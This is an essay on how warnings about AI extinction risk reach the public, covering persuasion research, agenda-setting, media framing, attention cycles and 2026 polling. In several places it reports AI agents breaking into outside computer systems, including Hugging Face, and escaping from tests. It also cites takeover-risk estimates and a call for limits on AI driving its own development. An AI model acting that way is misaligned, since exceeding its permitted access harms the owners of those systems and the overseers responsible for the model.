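The next warnings came from people in even more awkward positions. Paul Christiano had just joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation and its safety committee. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said that if people built AI as fast and easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Speaking for himself and not the board, he hoped people would do better, but he considered the risk exceptionally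 high even with realistic policies. A few weeks later Alexandr Wang of Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 statement, published the warning that led Representative Ansari to call for a ban on superintelligence. A rival company's mathematician had just claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's Claude, and Wang took this as a sign that AI would soon surpass people in nearly every field. He criticised the industry for "lazy thinking" in treating superintelligence as inevitable.

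The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, criticized Wang for not offering to slow Meta down or asking the government to intervene. Wang returned to the subject the next day in a post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), and wrote that the leaders of other laboratories had already said much of what he had said. By 2026 a senior executive who predicted that people might lose control of machines could defend himself by pointing out how ordinary the idea was, whereas in 2015 he would have had to defend the idea itself.

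Amodei went from warning about AI to proposing principles for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argued that the size of the danger depends on how people build and govern AI. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of his principles, including compulsory risk assessments and a speed limit that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

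### Why some speakers persuade more than others

Almost nobody can check a prediction about superintelligence, so people have to decide whom to trust. *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller, is the best-known account of how they do this. Zaller argues that most people take their opinions on distant subjects from elite cues, which are signals from prominent people or parties. A message changes someone's mind only if they receive it and then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at recognising and rejecting those from the other side.

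In Zaller's account, the people most open to the other side's message are often those who follow politics a little, because they pay enough attention to hear it but not enough to resist it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Democratic senator's warning goes out to Republican voters. Among those who ignore politics, 10% hear it and 90% of those accept it, so it persuades 9%. Among those who follow politics a little, 50% hear it and 60% of those accept it, so it persuades 30%. Among the keenest followers, 90% hear it but only 10% of those accept it, so it persuades 9%.

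People judge speakers by what they stand to gain, as well as by their party. In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued about how much power the courts should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he did at least as well as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest. Hinton gained credibility in a similar way when he expressed regret about his own work, as did Coxon when he gave up his job. Company heads gain less, because a warning about an all-powerful product can also advertise it. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, raised that possibility about the September warnings, when both companies were preparing to sell shares.

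In 1978 the psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons for distrusting a speaker. He may be unwilling to say what he believes, or his background may have given him a one-sided view. Resigning and giving up money answers the first doubt but not the second. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and the company attracts people who already think that AI could be catastrophic. Nearly half of those who signed *Pacing the Frontier* worked there. They were very likely sincere, but a warning from a thousand people at companies not known for concern about AI safety would be stronger evidence about the danger.

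Researchers have also tested whether it helps to tell people how many experts agree. They usually show some participants a sentence such as "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening", show the others nothing relevant, and compare their answers. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled 43 such experiments on climate change, vaccines and genetically engineered food. The message raised people's estimates of how far scientists agree by 0.55 standard deviations, but shifted their own beliefs about the facts by only 0.12. At those averages, about 71% of people who saw the message would give a higher estimate of scientific agreement than the median person who did not, but only 55% would score higher than that group's median on their own belief.

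A later experiment by Bojana Većkalov and colleagues, with 10,527 people in 27 countries, is even more relevant to warnings about extinction. The usual message about scientific agreement on climate change again corrected people's idea of what scientists think, by 0.47 standard deviations. It increased worry by about 0.05 standard deviations, which could have been chance, and didn't directly increase support for public action. Telling some participants that 88% of climate scientists also consider climate change a crisis made no additional difference. People who warn about AI similarly go from saying that a danger exists to saying how serious it is.

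Small shifts can still matter if they reach many people and last. In the Czech Republic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues found that 90% of doctors trusted the approved Covid vaccines, but the public thought only about half did. Telling people the true figure raised vaccination by around four percentage points, and the difference was still there nine months later. However, those people could act on the message at once by getting vaccinated, while someone whom Hubinger convinces about superintelligence has no comparable step to take.

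An accurate consensus message about AI would also sound much less impressive than one about climate change, because AI researchers agree far less about the danger than climate scientists do about warming. The typical estimate in the AI Impacts surveys was a 5% or 10% chance of disaster. A list of signatures does not show how many people declined to sign.

In three experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the effect of warnings about AI. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk became more concerned about catastrophe than those who read other headlines or none. This supports the claim that warnings raise concern, at least for a few minutes. But the researchers varied the subject of the headlines, not the speaker. Testing whether Hinton's reputation matters would require giving several groups the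 same warning, attributed to Hinton, a company head, an employee who had resigned, or nobody. Researchers would also need to question participants again some weeks later and ask which issues they would vote on, because people may become more concerned about AI risk without giving it more priority over other issues.

### When leaders disagree

Experts who disagree in public make each other less persuasive, even when one side is much larger. The psychologist Derek Koehler showed people how many economists agreed or disagreed with various claims. When he added a comment from one economist on each side, people found it harder to tell the claims that nearly all economists accepted from those that divided them. A television discussion between Tegmark and a sceptic also presents one expert from each side, although the balance of opinion on AI is itself in dispute.

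Zaller found that when political leaders agree, the people who follow politics most closely come to share their view, whatever their party, but when leaders divide, those people divide too. Early in the Vietnam War, the best-informed Americans, including liberals, were the most likely to support it. After prominent liberals turned against the war, well-informed liberals followed them, but well-informed conservatives did not.

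Opinion on AI extinction risk showed little sign of a partisan division for the first three years. The Center for AI Safety's press release of May 2023 mentioned a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought that AI threatened humanity's future. Agreement was higher among people who had voted for Donald Trump in 2020 (70%) than among Joe Biden's voters (60%). The signers of the 2025 statement, from Bannon to Rice, were also politically mixed.

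After Amodei's essay, Trump refused a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Axios reported that he also said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Meanwhile, the politicians calling for a pause were increasingly on the left. Sanders introduced his bill with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and in November told "the new Democratic majority" to pass a pause and a ban.

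Zaller's theory predicts that, in this situation, Republicans who follow politics closely will become less worried about extinction and Democrats who follow it closely will become more worried, with a much smaller gap among people who pay little attention. An experiment by the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope suggests that the effect could spread beyond those who follow politics closely. Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions on several issues, so they could truthfully tell some people that he supported a policy and others that he opposed it. Many Republicans followed him in either direction, especially those who knew little about politics. This result can still fit Zaller's theory, because the experiment told everyone Trump's position, while people who pay little attention to politics usually miss such cues in ordinary life.

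Two things make a rapid split between the parties less likely. First, Bannon and Beck give Republican voters a cue in the other direction, and Trump has been inconsistent. He signed a voluntary safety accord with the heads of AI companies two weeks after he refused a slowdown. Second, voters don't follow their party blindly. In experiments published in 2011, John Bullock found that voters who received substantial information about a policy gave that information at least as much weight as their party's position. But if the warnings become known mainly as Sanders's cause, more of them could widen the gap between the parties instead of persuading doubters.

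### Did the statements matter, or the machines?

Each wave of warnings came soon after a striking advance in AI, as the 2023 warnings did after ChatGPT, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the advance. A few pairs of similar warnings made at different times allow a rough comparison.

Hawking was at least as famous in 2014 as Hinton was in 2023, and his warning was just as stark. But Hinton's warning came after millions of people had used ChatGPT and seen it answer in fluent English, and within weeks a prime minister was responding publicly to the issue. The technology probably explains most of the difference in political response, although the 2015 letter was also milder and wasn't addressed to politicians.

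Amodei provides a closer comparison because he made similar claims eight months apart. In January 2026 he warned in a 38-page essay of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilisation-scale damage, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). That essay produced nothing like September's public agreement between rival chief executives, or the replies from the US president and the Chinese press. Between January and September, the companies' agents had broken into real computer systems. Amodei said he changed his position because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He did not say that a letter had convinced him. The state legislators behind the strongest American laws on advanced AI gave similar reasons. Their *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published five days before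 Coxon resigned, called the recent misbehaviour of AI agents a "warning shot".

The break-in doesn't fully explain the panic that Axios described either. It became public in July, but the panic began only in September, in the week of Coxon's posts. Coxon told people what the incident might lead to, in words they could pass on. The comparison with Leike also suggests that Coxon's words mattered, but less clearly, because the circumstances differed too. When Leike resigned in 2024, AI agents hadn't yet attacked anyone, so his audience was less receptive. But his message was also different. He complained that safety had taken second place to products, and did not write that everyone might die.

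The statements most clearly influenced other prominent people. Sunak was replying to a particular sentence signed by particular people. Altman promised to admit outside evaluators because Amodei had done so first. Hubinger might never have published his estimate if Coxon hadn't posted his own warning a few hours earlier. Among AI researchers as a whole, the AI Impacts surveys suggest that the 2023 statements changed what people said more than what they believed. It is harder to tell whether the 2026 warnings changed private opinions, because AI systems had changed so much by then that researchers had good reason to reconsider their views even without the warnings.

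## How does news coverage raise attention to the subject, and how fast does it fade?

Most people never read the May 2023 statement or Coxon's posts. Those who heard of them usually did so from a journalist or from someone who follows the news. Researchers have studied since the 1960s whether journalists can make people care about an issue just by covering it often, and the answer partly determines whether this coverage made any difference.

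### From the front page to the voter

During the 1968 US presidential campaign, the journalism professors Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also sorted by issue the political news in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that served the town. They reported in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972) that the issues with the most coverage were also the ones voters named most often, with a correlation of .97 (1 would be a perfect match). They called this agenda-setting, meaning that journalists affect which issues people think about, even if they don't change people's opinions on those issues.

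McCombs and Shaw compared the news with the priorities of voters who leaned towards a candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, those priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about the voters' own party. This suggests that voters weren't only noticing news about a favourite candidate whose priorities they already shared.

This still didn't show that the coverage caused the priorities. Editors may have covered what their readers already cared about, or both may have reacted to the same events. A woman whose brother was fighting in Vietnam would have cared about the war without reading about it in a newspaper. McCombs and Shaw accepted that they hadn't proved causation, but they thought the alternatives unlikely. Few voters had any other way to follow a national campaign, and five of the nine news sources were national, so they were unlikely to choose stories to suit Chapel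 Hill. This argument is weak for issues such as prices, which people notice when they shop, but much stronger for superintelligence, which nobody can observe in daily life.

In *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*, Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) altered newscasts to test whether coverage changes how people rank national problems. They paid people in New Haven, Connecticut, $20 to watch, on four successive days, what seemed to be a recording of the previous evening's newscast. In the first experiment, 13 people saw newscasts into which the researchers had spliced a total of 18 minutes of stories about weaknesses in American defence, and 15 others saw no stories about defence. The 13 ranked defence sixth among eight national problems on the first day and second a day after the last broadcast, while the other group's ranking hardly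 changed.

In a second experiment with 44 people, stories about pollution moved it from fifth place to second in importance, but stories about inflation had no effect. Those participants had already rated inflation's importance at 18.5 out of 20, so it could hardly rise. Extinction risk has plenty of room to rise, because few people start out thinking of it as a leading national problem.

The groups were tiny, and people watching in an office at Yale couldn't easily change the channel. But the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so neither editors' guesses about their audience nor outside events could explain the difference. They also found that viewers gave the problems in the news more weight when judging the president's performance, an effect they called priming. If the same holds for AI, months of news about it could make voters give AI more weight when judging a president,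 even if nobody's opinion of the technology changed.

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) describes a larger experiment outside the laboratory. The researchers recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets, and groups of these published articles on agreed subjects on dates the researchers had picked at random. Over the following week, Twitter users wrote 13,166 more posts than expected about the broad policy area, equal to about 63% of a normal day's total, or around 9% more discussion than usual across the week. That is a large increase for a few small outlets, although people who post about an issue don't necessarily rank it above others. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports later work with one major outlet and, as its title indicates,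 found that the outlet's influence was limited.

### Telling people what kind of problem it is

News coverage also affects how people understand a subject, through framing. The communication scholar Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them stand out, to promote a particular view of the problem, its cause or its solution. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a journalist could report the event as a security failure, which suggests stronger defenses, or as an early sign that people were losing control of AI, which suggests slowing down. Both stories would be accurate and keep AI in the news, but only the second has much to do with extinction. News about AI can therefore increase for months without drawing attention to extinction risk.

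Framing changes how people interpret a probability. Inside an AI laboratory, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something unprecedented. Axios compared it to Boeing's head of safety telling you before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The odds are the same, but the comparison makes the builder sound reckless. It also makes the estimate seem firmer than it is, because aircraft risk can be calculated from a long safety record, which superintelligence lacks.

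News outlets on the left and right have also framed the danger differently. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to sort the harms reported in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. One category, the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, appeared in 20% of the American articles. Outlets on the left tended to write about poor products, such as a ChatGPT with crude guardrails that users can easily break, while those on the right wrote more about AI powerful enough to cause mass harm or extinction. The evidence for this contrast is a set of examples, though, and outlets furthest to the right supplied only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

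### A small share of the news

The same three researchers give a figure for existential risk in a companion study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). It covers the same period but uses English-language news from 27 countries, including 16,312 articles that reported at least one harm from AI. An article could mention several harms, so the shares for different harms overlap.

| Danger | Share of articles reporting any harm |
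|---|---|
| Jobs, markets and other economic harm | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation, especially in politics | 18.5% |
| Privacy | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
| Environment | 1.9% |

Existential risk appeared in 7.2% of the articles about harm. Economic harm appeared three and a half times as often, and bias nearly twice as often. Only about 1,180 of all 42,853 articles collected on AI, or just under 3%, mentioned existential risk.

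Even that may overstate the coverage of extinction, because the category also included loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict. The figures are also rough because a language model did most of the sorting. The researchers compared its labels with their own for 1,060 harms and judged 14.6% of its labels plainly wrong. They could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge their readers are underrepresented.

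Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their articles, somewhat more often than left-leaning outlets, at 6.8%. This suggests that extinction risk is not naturally a left-wing cause, although Sanders took it up in 2026.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examines 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. The core argument concerned long-term risk, meaning existential or hypothetical dangers, in 11 pieces and concrete, short-term risks in 31. The other 32 weren't about risk. After ChatGPT came out, pieces on short-term risk increased much faster than pieces on long-term risk.

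Very few people wrote the Swedish warnings. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces, and people from industry, some of them writing with academics, wrote the other three. One mathematician wrote four. No politician or academic computer scientist wrote any. Sweden's computer scientists may have feared ridicule, or they may equally have thought the danger remote. We can't tell which from the opinion pages.

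These counts don't match many people's memory of 2023. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* complained that the public was getting a science-fiction version of AI, and quoted Nick Diakopoulos of Northwestern University on "the Hollywood-ification of the public's understanding". Diakopoulos was later one of the three researchers who arrived at the 7.2% figure. His comment and the figure may both be right, because an average over almost three years hides a burst that lasted a few weeks, and eleven of those months came before ChatGPT. Counting articles also gives a front-page headline about the end of humanity the same weight as a passing mention in a business report. McCombs and Shaw avoided this in 1968 by separating major stories from minor ones by length and position.

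If the share really was this low, agenda-setting may have had little chance to work. Bruinsma and colleagues cite an earlier Swedish study by Adam Shehata and Jesper Strömbäck, who found that people came to see heavily covered issues as more important over time, but found no such effect for issues that got little coverage.

### What one article or video can do

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that tries to raise awareness of such risks, has tested real news items and videos on Americans and Dutch people. It asked them to name likely causes of human extinction, showed them one item about AI, and asked again. More of them named AI the second time.

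This shows that people can take in the idea quickly, but it is weak evidence that they now fear AI. Someone who has just watched a video about AI killing everyone can guess the purpose of the next question. To prevent such guessing, Iyengar and colleagues told participants that their study was about how the public judges news programmes, and hid the important questions among many others. People may also name AI as a possible cause of extinction because they remember the video, without thinking extinction is at all likely.

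Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments had comparison groups, so their finding that warnings raise concern is more reliable, but they questioned people immediately afterwards. Iyengar and colleagues waited a day. A field experiment in Texas suggests that a week can make a large difference. During Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for governor, the political scientist Alan Gerber and colleagues randomized where and when his television advertisements ran. The advertisements raised his support considerably, but most of the gain had disappeared about a week later. People may forget a campaign advertisement sooner than the news that an AI researcher expects them to die, but an experiment that ends after ten minutes can't show whether they do.

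### Why attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, offered the best-known explanation of why public interest in a problem doesn't last. Writing soon after the first Earth Day, when Americans had suddenly become worried about pollution, he argued that attention to most domestic problems passes through five stages, whether or not the problem itself gets better:

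1. The problem exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is confident that it can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost, and who would have to give something up.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, and some other problem reaches the second stage.
5. The problem gets only occasional bursts of interest, though organisations founded in the second stage may carry on working.

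Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, most likely those that most people don't suffer from, that arise from arrangements benefiting many people or a powerful few, and that don't stay exciting for long. A family that can't pay its rent is reminded of the housing shortage every month, whether or not newspapers cover it. No one has experienced human extinction, so attention to it depends on journalists having something new to report, and one would expect that attention to rise steeply and fall quickly. There is also no group of victims to keep pressing officials after everyone else has lost interest, as there is after a flood.

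The third stage also fits. Slowing AI down would cost investors a great deal, and Trump refused to do it for fear of losing a race. But AI changes faster than the problems Downs had in mind, such as poverty, which looks much the same from one year to the next. New AI models give reporters a reason to return to the subject every few months.

Downs's model is hard to refute because he let each stage last any length of time, so almost any rise and fall will fit. Attention can also decline for reasons other than boredom. Nisbet (2006), who examined 25 years of news coverage, put more weight on where officials debate an issue, how interested parties lobby the media, whether reporters can find a story in it, and what else is competing for space. On that view, Tegmark could have been right in Seoul that companies were pushing extinction off the agenda, even if the public had not tired of it.

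A decline in attention matters less if officials have already acted. Hogwood (1985) and a co-author tested the issue-attention cycle on the US government and found that the government was busiest creating and reorganising agencies when public concern was at its height or just afterwards.

### Three years of rise and fall

Articles on AI in Swedish opinion pages increased sharply from January 2023. The later decline in attention is harder to measure, partly because the large counts of news articles stop in October 2024. By March 2026, the decline was obvious enough that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) took it for granted. In its account, people had begun to use AI at work, at school and for planning their children's birthday parties, and "collectively, we just stopped talking about the end of the world".

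That impression is exaggerated. Only six months earlier, Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody can use current methods to build a machine with the goals they intend, that a superintelligent machine would therefore almost certainly have goals that leave no room for people, and that governments must halt large-scale development everywhere. The book came out on 16 September 2025 and was on The New York Times' best-seller lists by 5 October.

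AI researchers had once dismissed the book's argument as science fiction, but major newspapers and magazines now gave the book serious reviews, even if many were hostile. The Guardian made it book of the day, and The New Yorker put it on a list of the year's best books. Stephen Marche ridiculed it in The New York Times, comparing it to a Scientology manual. Other critics raised objections that its supporters can try to answer. Adam Becker wrote in The Atlantic that the book lacked an evidence-based scientific case, and New Scientist's Jacob Aron called its argument fatally flawed.

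The book did less to keep the subject in the news. Most of the prominent reviews appeared between late August and the end of October 2025. The superintelligence statement, signed by Nobel laureates among others, came out in the same period. Five months later, a writer could introduce Soares as the man who hadn't moved on when everyone else had. Only a small part of the public buys such a book, and those buyers are probably interested already, so many more people will have read a reviewer's opinion of the book than its argument.

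In September 2026 the subject came back on a much larger scale. The view counts for Coxon's posts give some idea of how quickly interest in a single item fades. Axios reported over 110 million views the day after he published them. Four days later the figure was 169 million. If both numbers cover the same posts, nearly two-thirds of the views came in roughly the first day, and the rate then fell to about 15 million a day. Interest in the subject lasted longer than interest in the posts because other people kept adding to it. Hubinger did so within hours, Christiano the next day, Amodei on 12 September and Wang in November.

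### Break-ins or warnings?

The obvious candidates for a focusing event in 2026 are that summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. They gave reporters a recent case of AI systems doing real damage that nobody had asked for, which earlier warnings had lacked. But nobody died, there was nothing to film, and the incidents were easy to frame as a story about hacking.

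That may explain why the break-in at Hugging Face didn't cause a panic about extinction in July. People were paying attention to AI, but not especially to the possibility that it would kill them. Amodei's warning in January, before any of the break-ins, hadn't caused a panic either. In September, people who heard blunt talk of extinction already knew that AI agents had escaped from a test.

Three episodes are too few to prove that it takes both, especially as they differed in other ways. According to Axios, many people thought Hubinger's post, published weeks before a share sale that might value Anthropic at $2 trillion, was either a public-relations blunder or a deliberate attempt to advertise the company through fear. That gave business reporters a story even if they had no interest in extinction. Americans had also been turning against AI for some time over jobs, electricity bills and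 data centres, so many were inclined to believe bad things about the companies for reasons unrelated to superintelligence.

A daily count of articles that mention extinction, from early July to late September, would help separate the causes. A jump in mid-July would suggest that the break-ins raised attention, while a flat line until 8 September would point to Coxon and Hubinger. The difference matters to campaigners because they can publish a warning whenever they like but can't choose when an accident happens. However, a warning loses news value when people repeat it.

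## How many people think AI could end humanity, and how much does it weigh with them?

Most Americans tell pollsters that AI could end humanity, but very few seem to vote on it. On 13–15 September 2026, within a week of Coxon's posts, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults about the risk for Politico. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, which news outlets rounded up to two-thirds. Landymore (2026) added in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 22% saw a very small risk or none.

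Other pollsters got very different figures. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, 73% were concerned about human survival. (The sample size and dates below come from Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*.) In October, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos found that only a third saw a high risk of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. YouGov carried out the oldest poll in the table, from July 2023, for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution with AI, and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) published the results.

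| When | Who answered | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–21 July 2023 | 1,001 voters (YouGov for the AI Policy Institute) | Could AI eventually threaten the existence of the human race? | About 75% yes |
| October 2025 | American adults (Yahoo/YouGov) | How likely is AI to end humanity? | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults (Politico/Public First) | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
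| 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults (Quinnipiac) | How concerned are you that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
| October 2026 | American adults (ABC/Post/Ipsos) | How high is the risk of human extinction from the growth of AI? (one of several risks) | 33% high |

The table paraphrases the questions. Depending on which result they saw, a reader might think that a third of the country was alarmed or that three-quarters was. Opinion can't have swung that far between September and October, so most of the difference must come from the questions.

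### How the question changes the answer

The poll results differ less when one compares similar answers. In the Politico poll, 37% chose "almost certain" or "significant", which is close to the 33% who saw a high risk in the ABC poll. So roughly a third of Americans consider the danger serious, and about another quarter consider it moderate. The majority in the headlines depends on that second group, and "moderate" could mean a 2% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another.

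Polls tend to find higher figures when they ask about concern than when they ask about likelihood, because people can worry about things they don't expect to happen. A father who sees a 1% chance that AI will kill his children can reasonably tell Quinnipiac that he is very concerned, but he might tell Public First that the risk is very small. Quinnipiac also asked about a weaker claim, since a system can potentially threaten human survival without ever causing extinction.

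The figures are much lower when the question sets a time limit. In the spring of 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities found that about 9% of Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. YouGov's question that July used the word "eventually" instead of a time limit, and three-quarters said yes.

Extinction from AI also looks less alarming when a poll lists it with other risks. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase inequality, with extinction last. People who also have to rate hacking may reserve "high" for things they expect to happen. When Rethink Priorities made people choose the most likely cause of human extinction from a list of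 five, only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war.

People who fear for human survival may be thinking of humans misusing AI rather than of a machine out of control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% said AI agents acting on their own. Some of the 73% may therefore have had in mind a terrorist with an AI-designed virus, which is a different danger from the one in Coxon's posts.

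People also tend to agree with statements pollsters give them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In an experiment published in 1981, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked some Americans whether individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They asked others whether social conditions were more to blame, and about 57% agreed. The two figures add up to 117%, so if the groups were alike, at least 17% of people would have agreed with whichever statement they were given. Asking whether AI could threaten the human race invites agreement in the same way. A pollster could measure the effect by instead asking half the sample whether AI will never threaten the human race.

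The options offered matter just as much when polls ask what to do about AI. When Public First offered two, 48% wanted to pause development because AI was already good enough, and 31% wanted to continue for its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who back a pause would probably accept a milder measure. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll from the same month, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

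### Has concern grown since 2023?

Whether concern has grown since Tegmark said the danger was going mainstream depends on which polls one compares. In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, compared with Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026. But the July 2023 poll, whose wording is closer to Quinnipiac's, had already found about 75%, which suggests that concern has not risen.

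Poll results are easier to compare over time when the pollster repeats the same wording. Concern rose on two such questions, though both were about AI in general rather than extinction. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Fox News, December 2025) reported that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points from two years earlier. Quinnipiac has asked several times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that the share answering "more harm" rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%.

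In late September 2026 the figure was 53%, no higher than in March, although OpenAI's agents had since broken into Hugging Face, Coxon had resigned and Amodei had called for a slowdown. This doesn't prove that the warnings had no effect, because a person can become afraid of extinction without changing her mind about AI in daily life. But it suggests that the warnings didn't turn Americans against AI. Most were already against it in the spring, largely because of jobs and schools.

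### Where AI ranks

To measure how much an issue matters to voters, pollsters have to ask about other issues too. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) has the most useful figures because it included AI in a list of 16 issues. In this survey, published less than four weeks before the congressional midterms, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote. AI ranked eleventh, just behind gun policy and just ahead of the size of the federal government. The economy ranked first, at 84%.

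Voters could call as many of the 16 issues very important as they liked, and adding up the shares shows that the average voter chose about eight. AI's share, 44%, was slightly below average, and not everyone who chose it had extinction in mind.

Many surveys of public priorities don't ask about AI, so its absence from their results often isn't evidence that people are unconcerned. In April 2026, Pew Research Center asked Americans about 13 national problems, from inflation to domestic terrorism, but not about AI (*How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time*). Gallup's midterm survey of 1–19 October covered 11 topics, with the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran at the top (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). About half of voters called each of these three extremely important, and climate change came last at 29%, according to UA.News'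 *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*. AI was therefore either not on Gallup's list or rated extremely important by at least 29% of voters.

A large majority in favour of controlling AI doesn't show how much the issue affects people's votes. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published two relevant poll results a week apart. In one, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the other, about eight in ten voters put the economy or the cost of living among their top issues for the election, according to KSAT's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington* (2026). People in the AI poll were choosing priorities for AI policy, while those in the election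 poll were choosing what to vote on.

Open-ended questions are a stricter test of how much an issue matters to people. In October 2025, 28% of Americans told Gallup that the country's most important problem was the government or poor leadership, 24% the economy, 16% immigration and 6% healthcare, according to The Daily Beast's *CNN’s Data Guru Stunned by Americans’ Shift on the Economy*. AI was not among the answers the article reported. A partial government shutdown that month probably explains why so many people named the government. Two months later, AP-NORC let people name up to five issues for the government to work on, and about 40% named healthcare, according to WTOP News' *These are Americans’ biggest priorities for the government in 2026* (2025).

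Healthcare gives some idea of how much an issue's share can fall as the question gets stricter. In Pew's list, 68% of voters called it very important. About 40% named it when respondents could give five answers, and 6% did when Gallup asked for the most important problem. If AI's share fell in the same proportion from 44%, about 4% would name it as the most important problem. This estimate is rough because the polls were up to a year apart. AI's share could easily be lower, because extinction risk doesn't affect people's daily lives the way medical bills do.

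The September panic didn't displace inflation as Americans' top issue either. Inflation had held that position for four years, and YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans’ top issue* (2026) reports that its importance reached a new high in early October.

### How 630 worried voters become 30

A majority can see a real risk of extinction while only a few per cent call AI their top issue. If 1,000 voters answered as Public First's sample did, 630 would see at least a moderate risk. The other numbers in this example are invented. Of those 630 voters, 400 think any catastrophe is decades away and want Congress to deal with something nearer. Another 130 can't see how their vote would help, because neither candidate in their district has mentioned the subject. Another 70 have a more pressing problem, such as rent they can't pay or a son fighting in Iran. That leaves 30 of the 1,000, or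 3%, who tell a pollster that AI is their top issue.

The answers in this example don't contradict each other, because a question about the top issue records only what each voter ranks first. It counts a voter who ranks AI second the same as one who finds the danger absurd.

Timing matters because most people who expect a catastrophe don't expect it soon. In the Rethink Priorities survey, fewer than half as many people thought extinction was likely within ten years as within fifty.

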